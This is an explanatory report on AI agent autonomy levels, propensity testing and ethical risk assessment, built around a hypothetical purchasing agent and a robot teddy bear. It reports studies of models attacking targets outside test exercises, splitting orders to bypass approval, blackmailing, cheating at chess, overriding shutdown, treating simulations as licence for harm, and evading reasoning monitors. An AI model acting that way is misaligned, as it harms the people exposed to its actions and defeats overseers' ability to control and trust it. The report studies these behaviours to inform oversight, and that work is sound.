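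Feng and colleagues turned autonomy into five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What this would mean for purchasing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | The buyer runs the purchase and the agent helps when asked |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the buyer can take over any part of it |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and buys, but asks the buyer for her preferences and advice |
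| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the buyer only when it is stuck or needs her sign-off |
| L5 | Observer | The buyer can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think a single number leaves out too much. They score each system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. Autonomy alone would not distinguish AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, since both get 3. But AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy because it can only place stones in a simulated game, while Claude gets 3. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for both autonomy and efficacy.

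*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rates autonomy by how much the model controls the way a program runs. In a "simple processor", the program only prints the model's output. In a "router", the model picks one of several paths, and in a "tool call", it picks a tool and the inputs for it. A "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and when to stop. At the top of the scale, a "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

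### The purchasing agent with and without approval

With the £1,000 approval limit in place, the purchasing agent is at L4 on Feng's scale. It finds suppliers, compares quotes and places small orders by itself, but needs the buyer's approval for larger ones. If the manufacturer removes the approval step and leaves the buyer with a log and an off-switch, the agent moves to L5, even though the vendor hasn't changed the model.

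Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile shows more of what has changed:

| Dimension | With approval | Without approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 3: does most tasks alone but needs human input on critical decisions | 5: does every task without oversight |
| Efficacy | 2: limited effects, through other people | 3: substantial effects, through other people |
| Goal complexity | 3: breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | 3 |
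| Generality | 2: handles a set of closely related tasks | 2 |

The efficacy scores involve some judgement. The agent has the same tools in both columns, but in the right-hand one it can commit the firm to a £300,000 contract by itself. If the buyer still had to step in whenever something unusual happened, the autonomy score would be 4 instead of 5.

On Mitchell's scale, removing a human approval leaves the agent a multi-step agent, because it doesn't change which parts of the program the model controls. "Fully autonomous" therefore means different things to different writers. *Defining AI Agents* reports that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet, while *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places some browser and business agents already on sale at L5. The numbered levels don't correspond consistently across scales either. Staufer and colleagues match Kasirzadeh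 and Gabriel's autonomy level 3 with Feng's L2, but the purchasing agent scored 3 on the first scale and L4 on the second. A contract that limits an agent to "level 3" therefore has to name the scale.

All of these scores are based on the agent's settings. If the agent splits a £9,000 order into small ones, it is at L4 according to the settings but at L5 in practice, at least for that purchase. The settings also understate the agent's autonomy when the buyer approves everything without reading it. For this reason, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for evidence of how people review proposals: how long they take, how often they edit or reject one, and whether they notice wrong ones planted by a tester. The manufacturer could plant a few absurd orders each month and block the payments.

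Another option is to count human interventions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most a given number of them. Suppose the purchasing agent completes 70 of 100 test purchases with no approval and 95 with at most one approval each. Its scores are 0.70 and 0.95, and the difference shows how much it depends on the buyer. But raising the approval limit to £5,000 would increase the first score without improving the agent, so scores are hard to compare unless the approval policy stays the same.

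### Changes that no model release announces

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the level of autonomy is a setting in the software around the model, which an operator can adjust for each task, tool or organisation. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms typically keep people closely involved (L1 or L2) while they design an agent, but that the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by a new email or a change in a database. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

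Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows the same drift among individual users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and the product's design contributed as well as the models' abilities. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some of them had probably switched from approving the agent's actions to monitoring them. These figures come from one company's product, and mostly from programmers.

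A single decision can have a larger effect than this gradual drift. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so that an automated check reviews each action instead of the user having to approve it. An assessor who reopens the file only when a new model appears would miss that kind of change. They would also miss every change the manufacturer makes itself, such as raising a spending limit, adding a login to a supplier's system, or letting low stock trigger orders overnight.

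As a partial remedy, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue an "autonomy certificate" that sets the highest level at which an agent may run. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. The supplier login would therefore require a renewal, but a new buyer who approves everything would not, because neither the technology nor its environment has changed. The manufacturer would still need to track how its approvals work in practice.

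*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when approval can be relaxed, and deployers to match human intervention to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. If the manufacturer wants to relax its own approval limit based on past performance, it should score the orders the agent proposed before the buyer saw them, because a year of good orders may reflect her corrections. It should also start a new record when the vendor swaps the model, because the old record describes a different system.

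### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents at all. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
2. A fully autonomous agent, which can write and run its own code beyond preset constraints, could override human control.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify this.
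4. Agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

They support the claim that risk rises with autonomy by examining how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For example, an error by a simple processor produces only a false statement, but once a model chooses tools, the same error can lead to a wrong action, and over many steps errors build on one another.

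The control people keep may reduce risk very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which paid testers caught only about one in seven dangerous commands, while the company's automated check caught nearly nine in ten. If the manufacturer's buyer did no better than those testers, her checks would reduce the £20,000 expected loss from bad orders to about £17,000, whereas a careful buyer's would reduce it to £2,000. The study is the vendor's own, and its testers were not working on their own projects. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people for constant approval doesn't work, but points out that the automated check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. Even so, the result suggests that giving up control doesn't always add risk, and that the effect depends largely on how good the control was and what replaces it.

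The worry about overriding human control is more persuasive. People write guardrails for the actions they foresee, but an agent that writes its own code can do things they did not foresee. One response is to put the limits outside the agent's reach, like the spending limit in the payment system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise reject full autonomy unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are both robustly aligned and significantly limited. Mitchell and colleagues could correctly reply that an agent held inside such limits isn't fully autonomous in their sense, but then their conclusion applies to fewer systems than the title suggests. The limits also have to hold, and in several incidents in 2026, agents got past theirs during testing.

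Feng and colleagues suggest that more autonomy may help when information is too complex for a person to follow, because her intervention could make the result worse than if the agent had worked alone. Mitchell and colleagues' survey also finds that assistance, efficiency and relevance can improve with autonomy. The survey drew on product descriptions, news reports and earlier research and did not measure outcomes, so its failure to find a clear benefit is weak evidence that there is none. Still, that failure puts the burden of proof on a vendor who wants the approval step removed.

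Later work by two of the same researchers challenges the premise that partly autonomous agents are safer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that good oversight requires. Users who approve prompt after prompt stop paying attention, and people who no longer do a task lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more the machine does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi still want people in the loop, but they want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points, and employers to rotate overseers and keep their skills in practice. Without such measures, a partly autonomous agent may be hardly safer than a fully autonomous one.

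Even if all four premises hold, they support a ban on deployment better than a ban on development. An agent in a closed simulation can't spend anyone's money, and researchers may need to build such agents to find out how they fail. This distinction depends on keeping the agent contained, and a developer might still release it later or the simulation might leak.

Mitchell and colleagues close with a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The manufacturer's buyer cannot make such a comparison if she sees only the agent's own summary of a £9,000 order. She also needs the stock figures and the supplier's quote, and few enough orders a day that she has time to read them.

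## Testing what a system is trying to do

The buyer doesn't have time to read every order, so the directors also want to know what the agent does with the rest. In a capability test, testers give a system a task and record whether it succeeds. In a propensity test, they give it the chance to do something nobody asked for and record how often it does so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model might tend to take steps against being shut down without knowing which commands would work. Another model might be able to block a shutdown when told to, yet never do it unprompted.

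### Ability and tendency

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran both kinds of test on some of the same models in 2026. For the capability test, it built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told the models to take administrative control of a protected part. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

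A capability result is normally a minimum, because a model might do better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human helper. But AISI's test was also easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats including disabled model safeguards, no human defenders responding, and a network mistake that gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test also can't show whether a model would break into a network without being told to, because AISI instructed these models to do so.

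AISI's propensity test addressed that second question. It gave the models a security exercise inside a simulation and counted how often they attacked software outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. An assessor who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's capability result, in which it never got into Zero Energy, would have missed that it sometimes attacked targets nobody had given it.

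These percentages count completed attacks, so they still depend on both a model's tendency to attack and its ability to succeed. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it rarely tried or because it tried and failed.

A risk assessment needs both the attempt rate and the success rate because the risk depends on their product. Suppose the manufacturer makes 1,000 purchases a year above the approval limit. This year's agent tries to get round the buyer in 2% of them and succeeds half the time, which makes 10 unreviewed purchases. If next year's model tries in 6% of cases and still succeeds half the time, there will be 30, but a capability test would show no change. If it tries in 2% of cases but always succeeds, there will be 20, an increase that counting attempts would miss.

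Propensities also need a different kind of scale. More ability rarely makes a system worse at a task, but a purchasing agent can consult the buyer too little or too much. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each task a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. A system with propensity θ then succeeds with probability

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

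Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, *a* sets how sharply success falls off near the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. In their example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the system should take the $30 gamble. They set the limits for this question at −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With *a* at about 1.65, a system midway between the limits, at −1, is certain to choose well. A system at 1 has a chance of about 0.54, and one at 2 is too cautious and has a chance of only 0.17. If we remove the upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula becomes a standard one for capabilities, in which more ability always means a higher chance of success.

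Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models towards one extreme or the other of a tendency. The propensities they estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The tendencies were mild, such as preferring red to blue, and the questions were multiple choice, so the scores can't be used to predict how an agent with access to a payment system will act. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits and notes that the EU's code of practice for AI suggests considering propensities.

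### How to build a propensity test

To test whether the purchasing agent tends to bypass the buyer, an assessor first gives it a goal, such as keeping the production line supplied. She then adds a conflict, such as the line needing parts by Thursday when the buyer takes three days to approve anything. She leaves a wrong action available without mentioning it, in this case a supplier who will accept ten small orders. She also sets up a control condition that is identical except that the buyer answers within a minute. She runs each version many times.

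Suppose the agent splits the order in 24 of 200 runs with the slow buyer and in 4 of 200 with the fast one. The odds of splitting are then nearly seven times as high with the slow buyer (24 to 176) as with the fast one (4 to 196), so most of the splitting in this test depends on the delay. Without the fast-buyer control, she would know only that the agent splits 12% of orders, possibly because of the supplier's lot sizes.

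In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI (2026) applied this design to 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces, collecting 628,653 runs. In one workplace, an assistant picks out the messages that a chief executive needs to see. One message recommends discontinuing the assistant, and the wrong action is to suppress it. Another language model judged each run against a written description of the wrong action.

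The researchers varied 12 features of these situations independently. Six, such as a threat to replace the model or a human review of its actions, were "strategic", meaning they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goal. The other six, such as the calendar date or the amount of irrelevant text, were not. The researchers compared odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points.

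The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, setting that goal against what people wanted, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. When a stated goal or a conflict clearly affected a model, it made misbehaviour more frequent in 92% of cases. Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of what all 12 features explained. Järviniemi and colleagues found no sign that this share changes with model capability, but more capable models reacted more strongly to conflict.

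That last result may be less worrying than it sounds. It was especially large for the newest Claude models in the study, particularly in a workplace scenario where the user asks for an email opposing an urgent purchase. The models often failed to send the email because they first asked the user to clarify. The study counted this as misbehaviour, but asking may have been sensible.

Whether the wrong action would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences didn't strongly drive the misbehaviour, but they admit that their clues about consequences were subtler than their threats, which often ran to several paragraphs.

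Järviniemi and colleagues' first versions usually produced no misbehaviour, so they changed the workplaces until some appeared. Choosing scenarios this way can make a later change seem to reduce misbehaviour when it has no effect. Suppose the assessor tries twenty stories on the purchasing agent and keeps the one that gave 6 split orders in 50 runs. Some of those 6 were probably due to chance, so another 50 runs would tend to give fewer even if she changed nothing. If she removes the deadline before those runs, she may wrongly conclude that the deadline caused the splitting. The researchers made their comparisons more reliable by testing their changes on random combinations of features and models, but the rates still come from situations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

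Different tests can even give opposite results about which of two models misbehaves more often. OpenAI reports that in its alignment evaluations GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but AISI found it more likely to attack targets outside its exercise. Both findings can be right, because a model may respect most limits better than its predecessor and still break one kind of limit more often. If the vendor tells the directors that the new model is better behaved, the directors should ask in which situations it behaves better.

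### One attack and five explanations

In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked anything. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Asking first may not mean that Astra was more careful, since the reply it acted on didn't permit anything specific. At least five explanations fit Astra's behaviour.

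| Explanation | What a tester could change | What we would expect if the explanation is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pursued goal: the model will use any means that completes the task | Make the attack useless for the task | It stops attacking and looks for another way |
| A learned habit: training rewarded pressing on in exercises like this | Make the attack useless for the task | It often attacks anyway |
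| Role-play: the model is acting the part of a hacker | Put the same forbidden shortcut into a dull office job | It leaves the shortcut alone |
| A misunderstood instruction: the model took the targets to be allowed | State the limits plainly and answer its request with "no" | It stays within the limits |
| An unrealistic test: the signs of simulation imply that no one can be hurt | Make the setting more realistic | It attacks less often |

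AISI tried one of these changes by rewriting the instructions so that they plainly limited the exercise to a list of local systems. Even then, GPT-6 Astra now and then carried through an attack on a target on the simulated internet, so a misunderstanding about the limits can't easily explain every case, though it may explain some. AISI also notes more generally that a model that misbehaves in a test might not be working against anyone's wishes. It might delete important material because its instructions conflict or because it has misread them.

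Anthropic has run more of these comparisons on its own models. In some evaluations, a set-up mistake had let the models reach real systems. Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the records of those evaluations and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that the model had carelessly assumed it had permission.

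The result for Claude Mythos 5 was different. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, but its actions hardly changed when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief that it was in a simulation explains its behavior poorly. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had kept trying to solve its task even where this could do harm.

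Those experiments don't show whether an agent is pursuing a goal or following a habit. The difference matters to the directors because an agent that pursues a goal will look for another way to reach it when they block the first. If it splits orders to save time and they forbid splitting, it may start describing routine orders as emergencies. If the splitting is only a habit, removing whatever triggers it may be enough.

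### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who also worked at AISI, compare some of this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words into new phrases. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted all the signs his own chimpanzee, Nim, made. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange.

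They see the same weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. Too many claims rest on anecdotes, too few studies have control conditions, the theory is unclear, and researchers write about beliefs and intentions without enough evidence for them. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 deceives a worker on a hiring site into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using the site and had operated the browser for the model.

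Summerfield and colleagues give a more mixed assessment of a study of cheating at chess. OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and they accept that it often cheated. DeepSeek R1 tried this in 8% of games. But the study also counted merely unexpected moves as cheating, and some of those may just have been bad moves.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model acting as a company's assistant learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed him. The scenario closed off other ways of reaching the model's goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment shows that a model can blackmail someone, but it is weak evidence of how often models would do so in an ordinary office.

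For shutdown experiments, they suggest a comparison with a task that doesn't involve shutdown. In some of these experiments, a researcher tells a model to finish a set of maths problems at all costs and also to shut down, and the model sometimes overrides the shutdown. In the comparison, another model has instructions to recommend one dessert and information that a different one is better. Nobody would call wavering between desserts an attempt at survival, so if this model wavers in much the same way, conflicting instructions may explain both results.

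Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several objections, including that a single case is enough if we are worried about the worst outcome. They agree that anecdotes are useful for drawing attention to a risk, but reply that one case may not be repeatable, much as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. They also concede that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, and that researchers may sometimes have to publish before they have run every control.

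Another objection is that a dangerous ability is a risk whether or not the model is inclined to use it. They reply that this risk is of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is only partly reassuring for the manufacturer, because a compliant agent may also carry out a careless instruction, or one that a fraudster has put in an email.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that the stakes are too high to wait for rigorous evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that letting the stakes affect how we judge evidence encourages groupthink. An assessor can accept this and still act early by keeping the agent's spending limit in place while the evidence is weak, without recording that the agent is scheming.

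*Propensity Inference* is largely an attempt to meet these criticisms. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their plan in advance, included control conditions and reported rates across many situations. They made less progress on theory. They acknowledge that they could not say explicitly what the models took to be true or what outcomes the models were acting towards, so their results don't directly show whether any model schemes.

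Part of the criticism has also weakened since 2025, because several agents have overstepped their limits on real systems, not only in invented stories. The warning against reading intentions into behaviour has held up better.

### When a system recognises a test

Researchers say a model has evaluation awareness when it shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. Summerfield and colleagues are wary of the phrase. A model that can tell records of tests from records of ordinary use doesn't necessarily know whether it is being tested itself, just as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its computer is indoors. Risk assessors need only check whether the model behaves differently when there are signs of a test.

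A model might behave better in a test than in real use, or it might do more damage because nothing in the test seems real. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 case as a simulation, and the model committed a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. On a live system, they might take such actions less than 30% of the time, or they might justify them as Mythos 5 did, by claiming that the system was simulated.

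Making a test more realistic helps less than one would hope. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and found the most in recent Claude models. Adding irrelevant material, as a real inbox would have, only modestly changed how often the models made these remarks. Even an open conflict between the model and its users changed the odds of such a remark by a factor of two at most. Unlike a laboratory, the manufacturer can replay last month's real orders and compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in the live log.

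### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer or act. This text does not always show why the model did what it did. Summerfield and colleagues report that when researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to an exam question, the models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the original run without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. The model was also more willing to admit possible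 harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Automatic monitors have the same weakness. Anthropic found that one set of monitors, which check written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning persuasively described the environment as simulated. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could also evade its monitors, though so far mainly in tests where OpenAI had instructed them to.

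Written reasoning is still a good source of hypotheses. If the purchasing agent writes that ten small orders will avoid a delay, the assessor knows which delay to remove in the next test. If it doesn't mention a delay, she has learned very little and should run the test anyway.

### What a passed or a failed test supports

Suppose the agent splits no orders in 50 runs. By a common rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is three divided by the number of clean runs, or 6% here. If the agent makes 1,000 purchases a year above the approval limit, that rate would mean 60 split orders a year. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit falls to 0.1%, or one order a year. The assessor can then report that this version of the agent, with these tools and instructions, very probably splits fewer than one in a thousand orders of the kind she tested, but she can't conclude from this that the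 agent doesn't try to avoid approval.

The phrase "of the kind she tested" is an important restriction. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave, because the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. AISI found past incidents useful for designing tests, but says that the problem of spotting failures no earlier model has shown is still unsolved.

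A failed test supports a firmer claim than a passed one, because a single split order shows that the agent can and sometimes does split orders, while no number of clean runs could completely rule that out. The assessor should add order-splitting to the list of hazards and ask for a safeguard against it, even if the test scenario was far-fetched. She can't use the test's failure rate to predict how often the agent will split orders in ordinary work. To explain the behaviour, she needs a control condition that changes it, and even then she should state only what the behaviour depends on and leave the agent's motives open.

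Either kind of result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that propensity depends on the conditions in which an agent works, including the other agents it meets, and that the less a company knows about those conditions, the more it has to rely on capability tests. The manufacturer will be in this position once its suppliers start using their own sales agents. It can test its purchasing agent against simulated sales agents and run joint tests with its largest suppliers, but it can't test against agents it has never met. For dealings with those agents, it should set the purchasing agent's permissions according to the damage the agent could do with them, even if it has rarely misbehaved.

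## How an ethical risk assessment is carried out

Suppose testers find that the purchasing agent splits orders in 24 of 200 trial runs when the buyer is slow to answer. That finding takes up one line in an ethical risk assessment. Other lines cover misleading suppliers, leaking their prices and any other risks the assessors can think of. For each line, the assessors judge how serious the risk is and choose a measure to reduce it. BS 8611, the British guide to robot ethics, is the obvious place to look for a method.

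### Harm, hazard and risk in BS 8611

*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) quotes the guide's main definitions. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", and an ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given "the frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard". A child who talks to a toy for four hours a day has more exposure than one who picks it up at weekends. The definition includes the severity of the exposure but not the severity of the harm itself, which assessors also need to judge.

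BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, the proposal for the new edition of the guide, explains that new types of robots had appeared with ethical problems of their own. It also warns that the measures in the guide may not be enough in every situation. The 2023 edition updated the table of hazards and two clauses so that users could identify ethical risks better, and its other changes were editorial, according to BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023). In the first edition, one of those clauses contained ethical guidelines and the other covered checking that measures work.

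The manufacturer can borrow the method, but the first edition wasn't written for products like the company's purchasing agent. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade article that goes through that edition clause by clause, notes that the foreword lists "non-embodied autonomous systems" as an area the guide did not address. The foreword also rules out claims of compliance, because the document offers only guidance. If a vendor had advertised its agent as compliant with that edition, the directors should have asked what the vendor meant.

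### Wronging someone without harming them

In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) object that the BS 8611 definition focuses on harm. A reckless driver who hits nobody may still have wronged other people on the road, although he harmed none of them. People can also be harmed without being wronged, as when a supplier loses an order to a cheaper rival.

Douglas and colleagues define an ethical risk as the possibility that someone connected with an AI system will fail in an ethical responsibility towards someone else. Suppose a manufacturer keeps its suppliers' confidential prices where an AI agent can forward them to anyone, and assessors put the chance of a leak at 1% a year. If they consider only harm, they will give this risk a low score and see a year without a leak as a success. Under this definition, the manufacturer failed in its duty to protect the prices as soon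 as it set the system up that way, even if no leak ever happens.

Douglas and colleagues reject the view that a wrong is simply a harm to social well-being, which would mean that the old definition already covers wrongs. They reject it because it hides cases in which an act causes harm without wronging anyone, or the reverse. It also doesn't explain what is wrong with imposing a risk on someone when the risk never comes about.

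To find such cases, Douglas and colleagues ask who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. A passenger in a self-driving taxi has chosen to get in, but pedestrians on the street have not chosen the risk and can do little to stop the company from operating there. Douglas and colleagues say that the company dominates the pedestrians unless rules or responsibilities limit its power over them. The manufacturer is in a similar position towards its suppliers because it decides how the agent works and benefits from it, while the suppliers are exposed to the agent's mistakes.

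The drawback is that assessors must first agree on what each party owes the others, and a manufacturer and a small supplier may disagree about that. Still, assessors can use the account to ask of every line whether anyone would have a fair complaint even if nothing went wrong, which is a useful question.

### From description to review

Winfield and Winkle divide risk assessment into three stages: finding hazards, judging the risks and deciding what to do about them. In practice, assessors also have to prepare beforehand and check afterwards.

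Assessors begin by describing the system, its technology and its intended use. Next, they list the people it could affect, including people who never use it. Douglas and colleagues recommend finding these people by tracing the whole process the system is part of. When researchers did this for an AI that designs attachments for surgical robots, they found eight affected groups, including the people who 3D-print the attachments and the radiologists who supply the scans. For the purchasing agent, the list would include suppliers, the buyer, the accounts staff and the workers who stand idle when parts don't arrive.

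The assessors then look for hazards. The table in BS 8611 is a good start, but it rarely brings up problems specific to one product. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that safety engineers use to examine complex systems. A group takes one function at a time and combines it with a guide word: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition, never. They ask what would happen if the function differed in that way from what the user expects. The group can also apply the words to the system's autonomy or physical design.

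Researchers tried this guide-word method on Ari, a humanoid assistive robot. One of Ari's functions was to judge from a person's face and activity whether she might be lonely, and if so to offer a video call with a relative. Using the guide word "more", the group imagined Ari offering calls to someone who wasn't lonely, until she began to doubt her own feelings. Combining "more" with "autonomy", they imagined the robot learning, without its user realising, when she did and didn't want it to watch her. The group recorded 21 hazards, two of which were not fully covered in BS 8611. This is weak evidence for the method, because the five participants were the researchers themselves and they ran out of time for some guide words, but the method takes little effort to try. For the purchasing agent, "early" could mean orders placed before the buyer has settled the design, and "in addition" could mean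 emails to suppliers that nobody requested.

Outsiders are likely to notice different problems. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), members of community groups discussed robots meant to support people's well-being. Their worries included inappropriate attachment and misuse of personal data, and they wanted makers to test the robots on a wide range of people.

BS 8611 gives assessors a benchmark for judging likelihood and severity, which is that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human doing the same thing. This helps where somebody has kept records of what humans do. The manufacturer can compare the agent's wrong orders with those of its human buyers, but it probably doesn't know how often those buyers have misled a supplier.

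Designers should first try to remove the hazard from the design. If that isn't practicable, they should add safeguards and also tell users about any remaining risks. Warning suppliers that "our agent may make mistakes" is therefore a poor substitute for building an agent that cannot see rival bids.

The first edition suggests six ways to check the measures: trying them out with users, verifying the software, asking experts, studying the economic and social effects, reviewing the legal position, and testing for compliance. It cautions that autonomous systems can do unexpected things, so the checker should examine why a system makes a decision as well as what it does. A propensity test with a control condition is one way to start investigating the reasons. Finally, the assessors choose a date or an event that will prompt a review of the whole assessment.

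Two other standards take different approaches. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, defines ethical risk as "a risk to ethical values". Its users first ask the people concerned which values matter to them, then rank the answers and turn them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. If suppliers say they value confidentiality, the requirement might be that the agent can never open two suppliers' quotes in the same session. ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on impact assessment, in which an organisation assesses and documents how an AI system and its foreseeable uses could benefit or harm individuals, groups and society. The manufacturer could use IEEE 7000 if it were building the agent, but because it is buying one, BS 8611's hazard list and an impact assessment will be more useful.

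### A robot teddy bear

The clearest published example concerns RoboTED, a fictional toy bear that Winfield also describes on his blog. Winfield and Winkle specify that the bear recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories, answers questions, sings, and has a childminder mode that lets parents watch, listen and speak through it. Winfield mentions elsewhere on the blog that he had joined the group that drafted BS 8611, so he is not a neutral tester of the method.

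The assessment has 13 hazards, each with a level of high (H), medium (M) or low (L). Here are seven of them.

| Hazard | What could happen | Level | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tripping | Someone falls over the bear as it crawls | M | Make an audible crawling sound |
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | M | Explore a "needs to sleep now" function |
| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | M | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
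| Over-trust by the child | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | H | Use the parents' own voices in childminder mode |
| Over-trust by the parents | They come to rely on the bear to mind the child | H | Remove the childminder function |
| Privacy | Someone steals images or recordings of the child | M | Delete personal data immediately after use |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can find out how an accident happened | H | Build in a secure log of the last few hours |

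The assessment suggested a new function (sleep) and led Winfield and Winkle to drop another. The case of the child who can't tell who is listening is particularly well observed, because she could be wrong either way. She may confide something she thinks is private while her parents are listening, or tell the bear something she hopes they will hear when nobody is listening.

It also revealed several hazards that BS 8611 didn't list, including weak security and the missing log. Winfield and Winkle sensibly conclude that the guide's list is a starting point. They add that the process is subjective and depends on assessors who think critically and creatively about what could go wrong.

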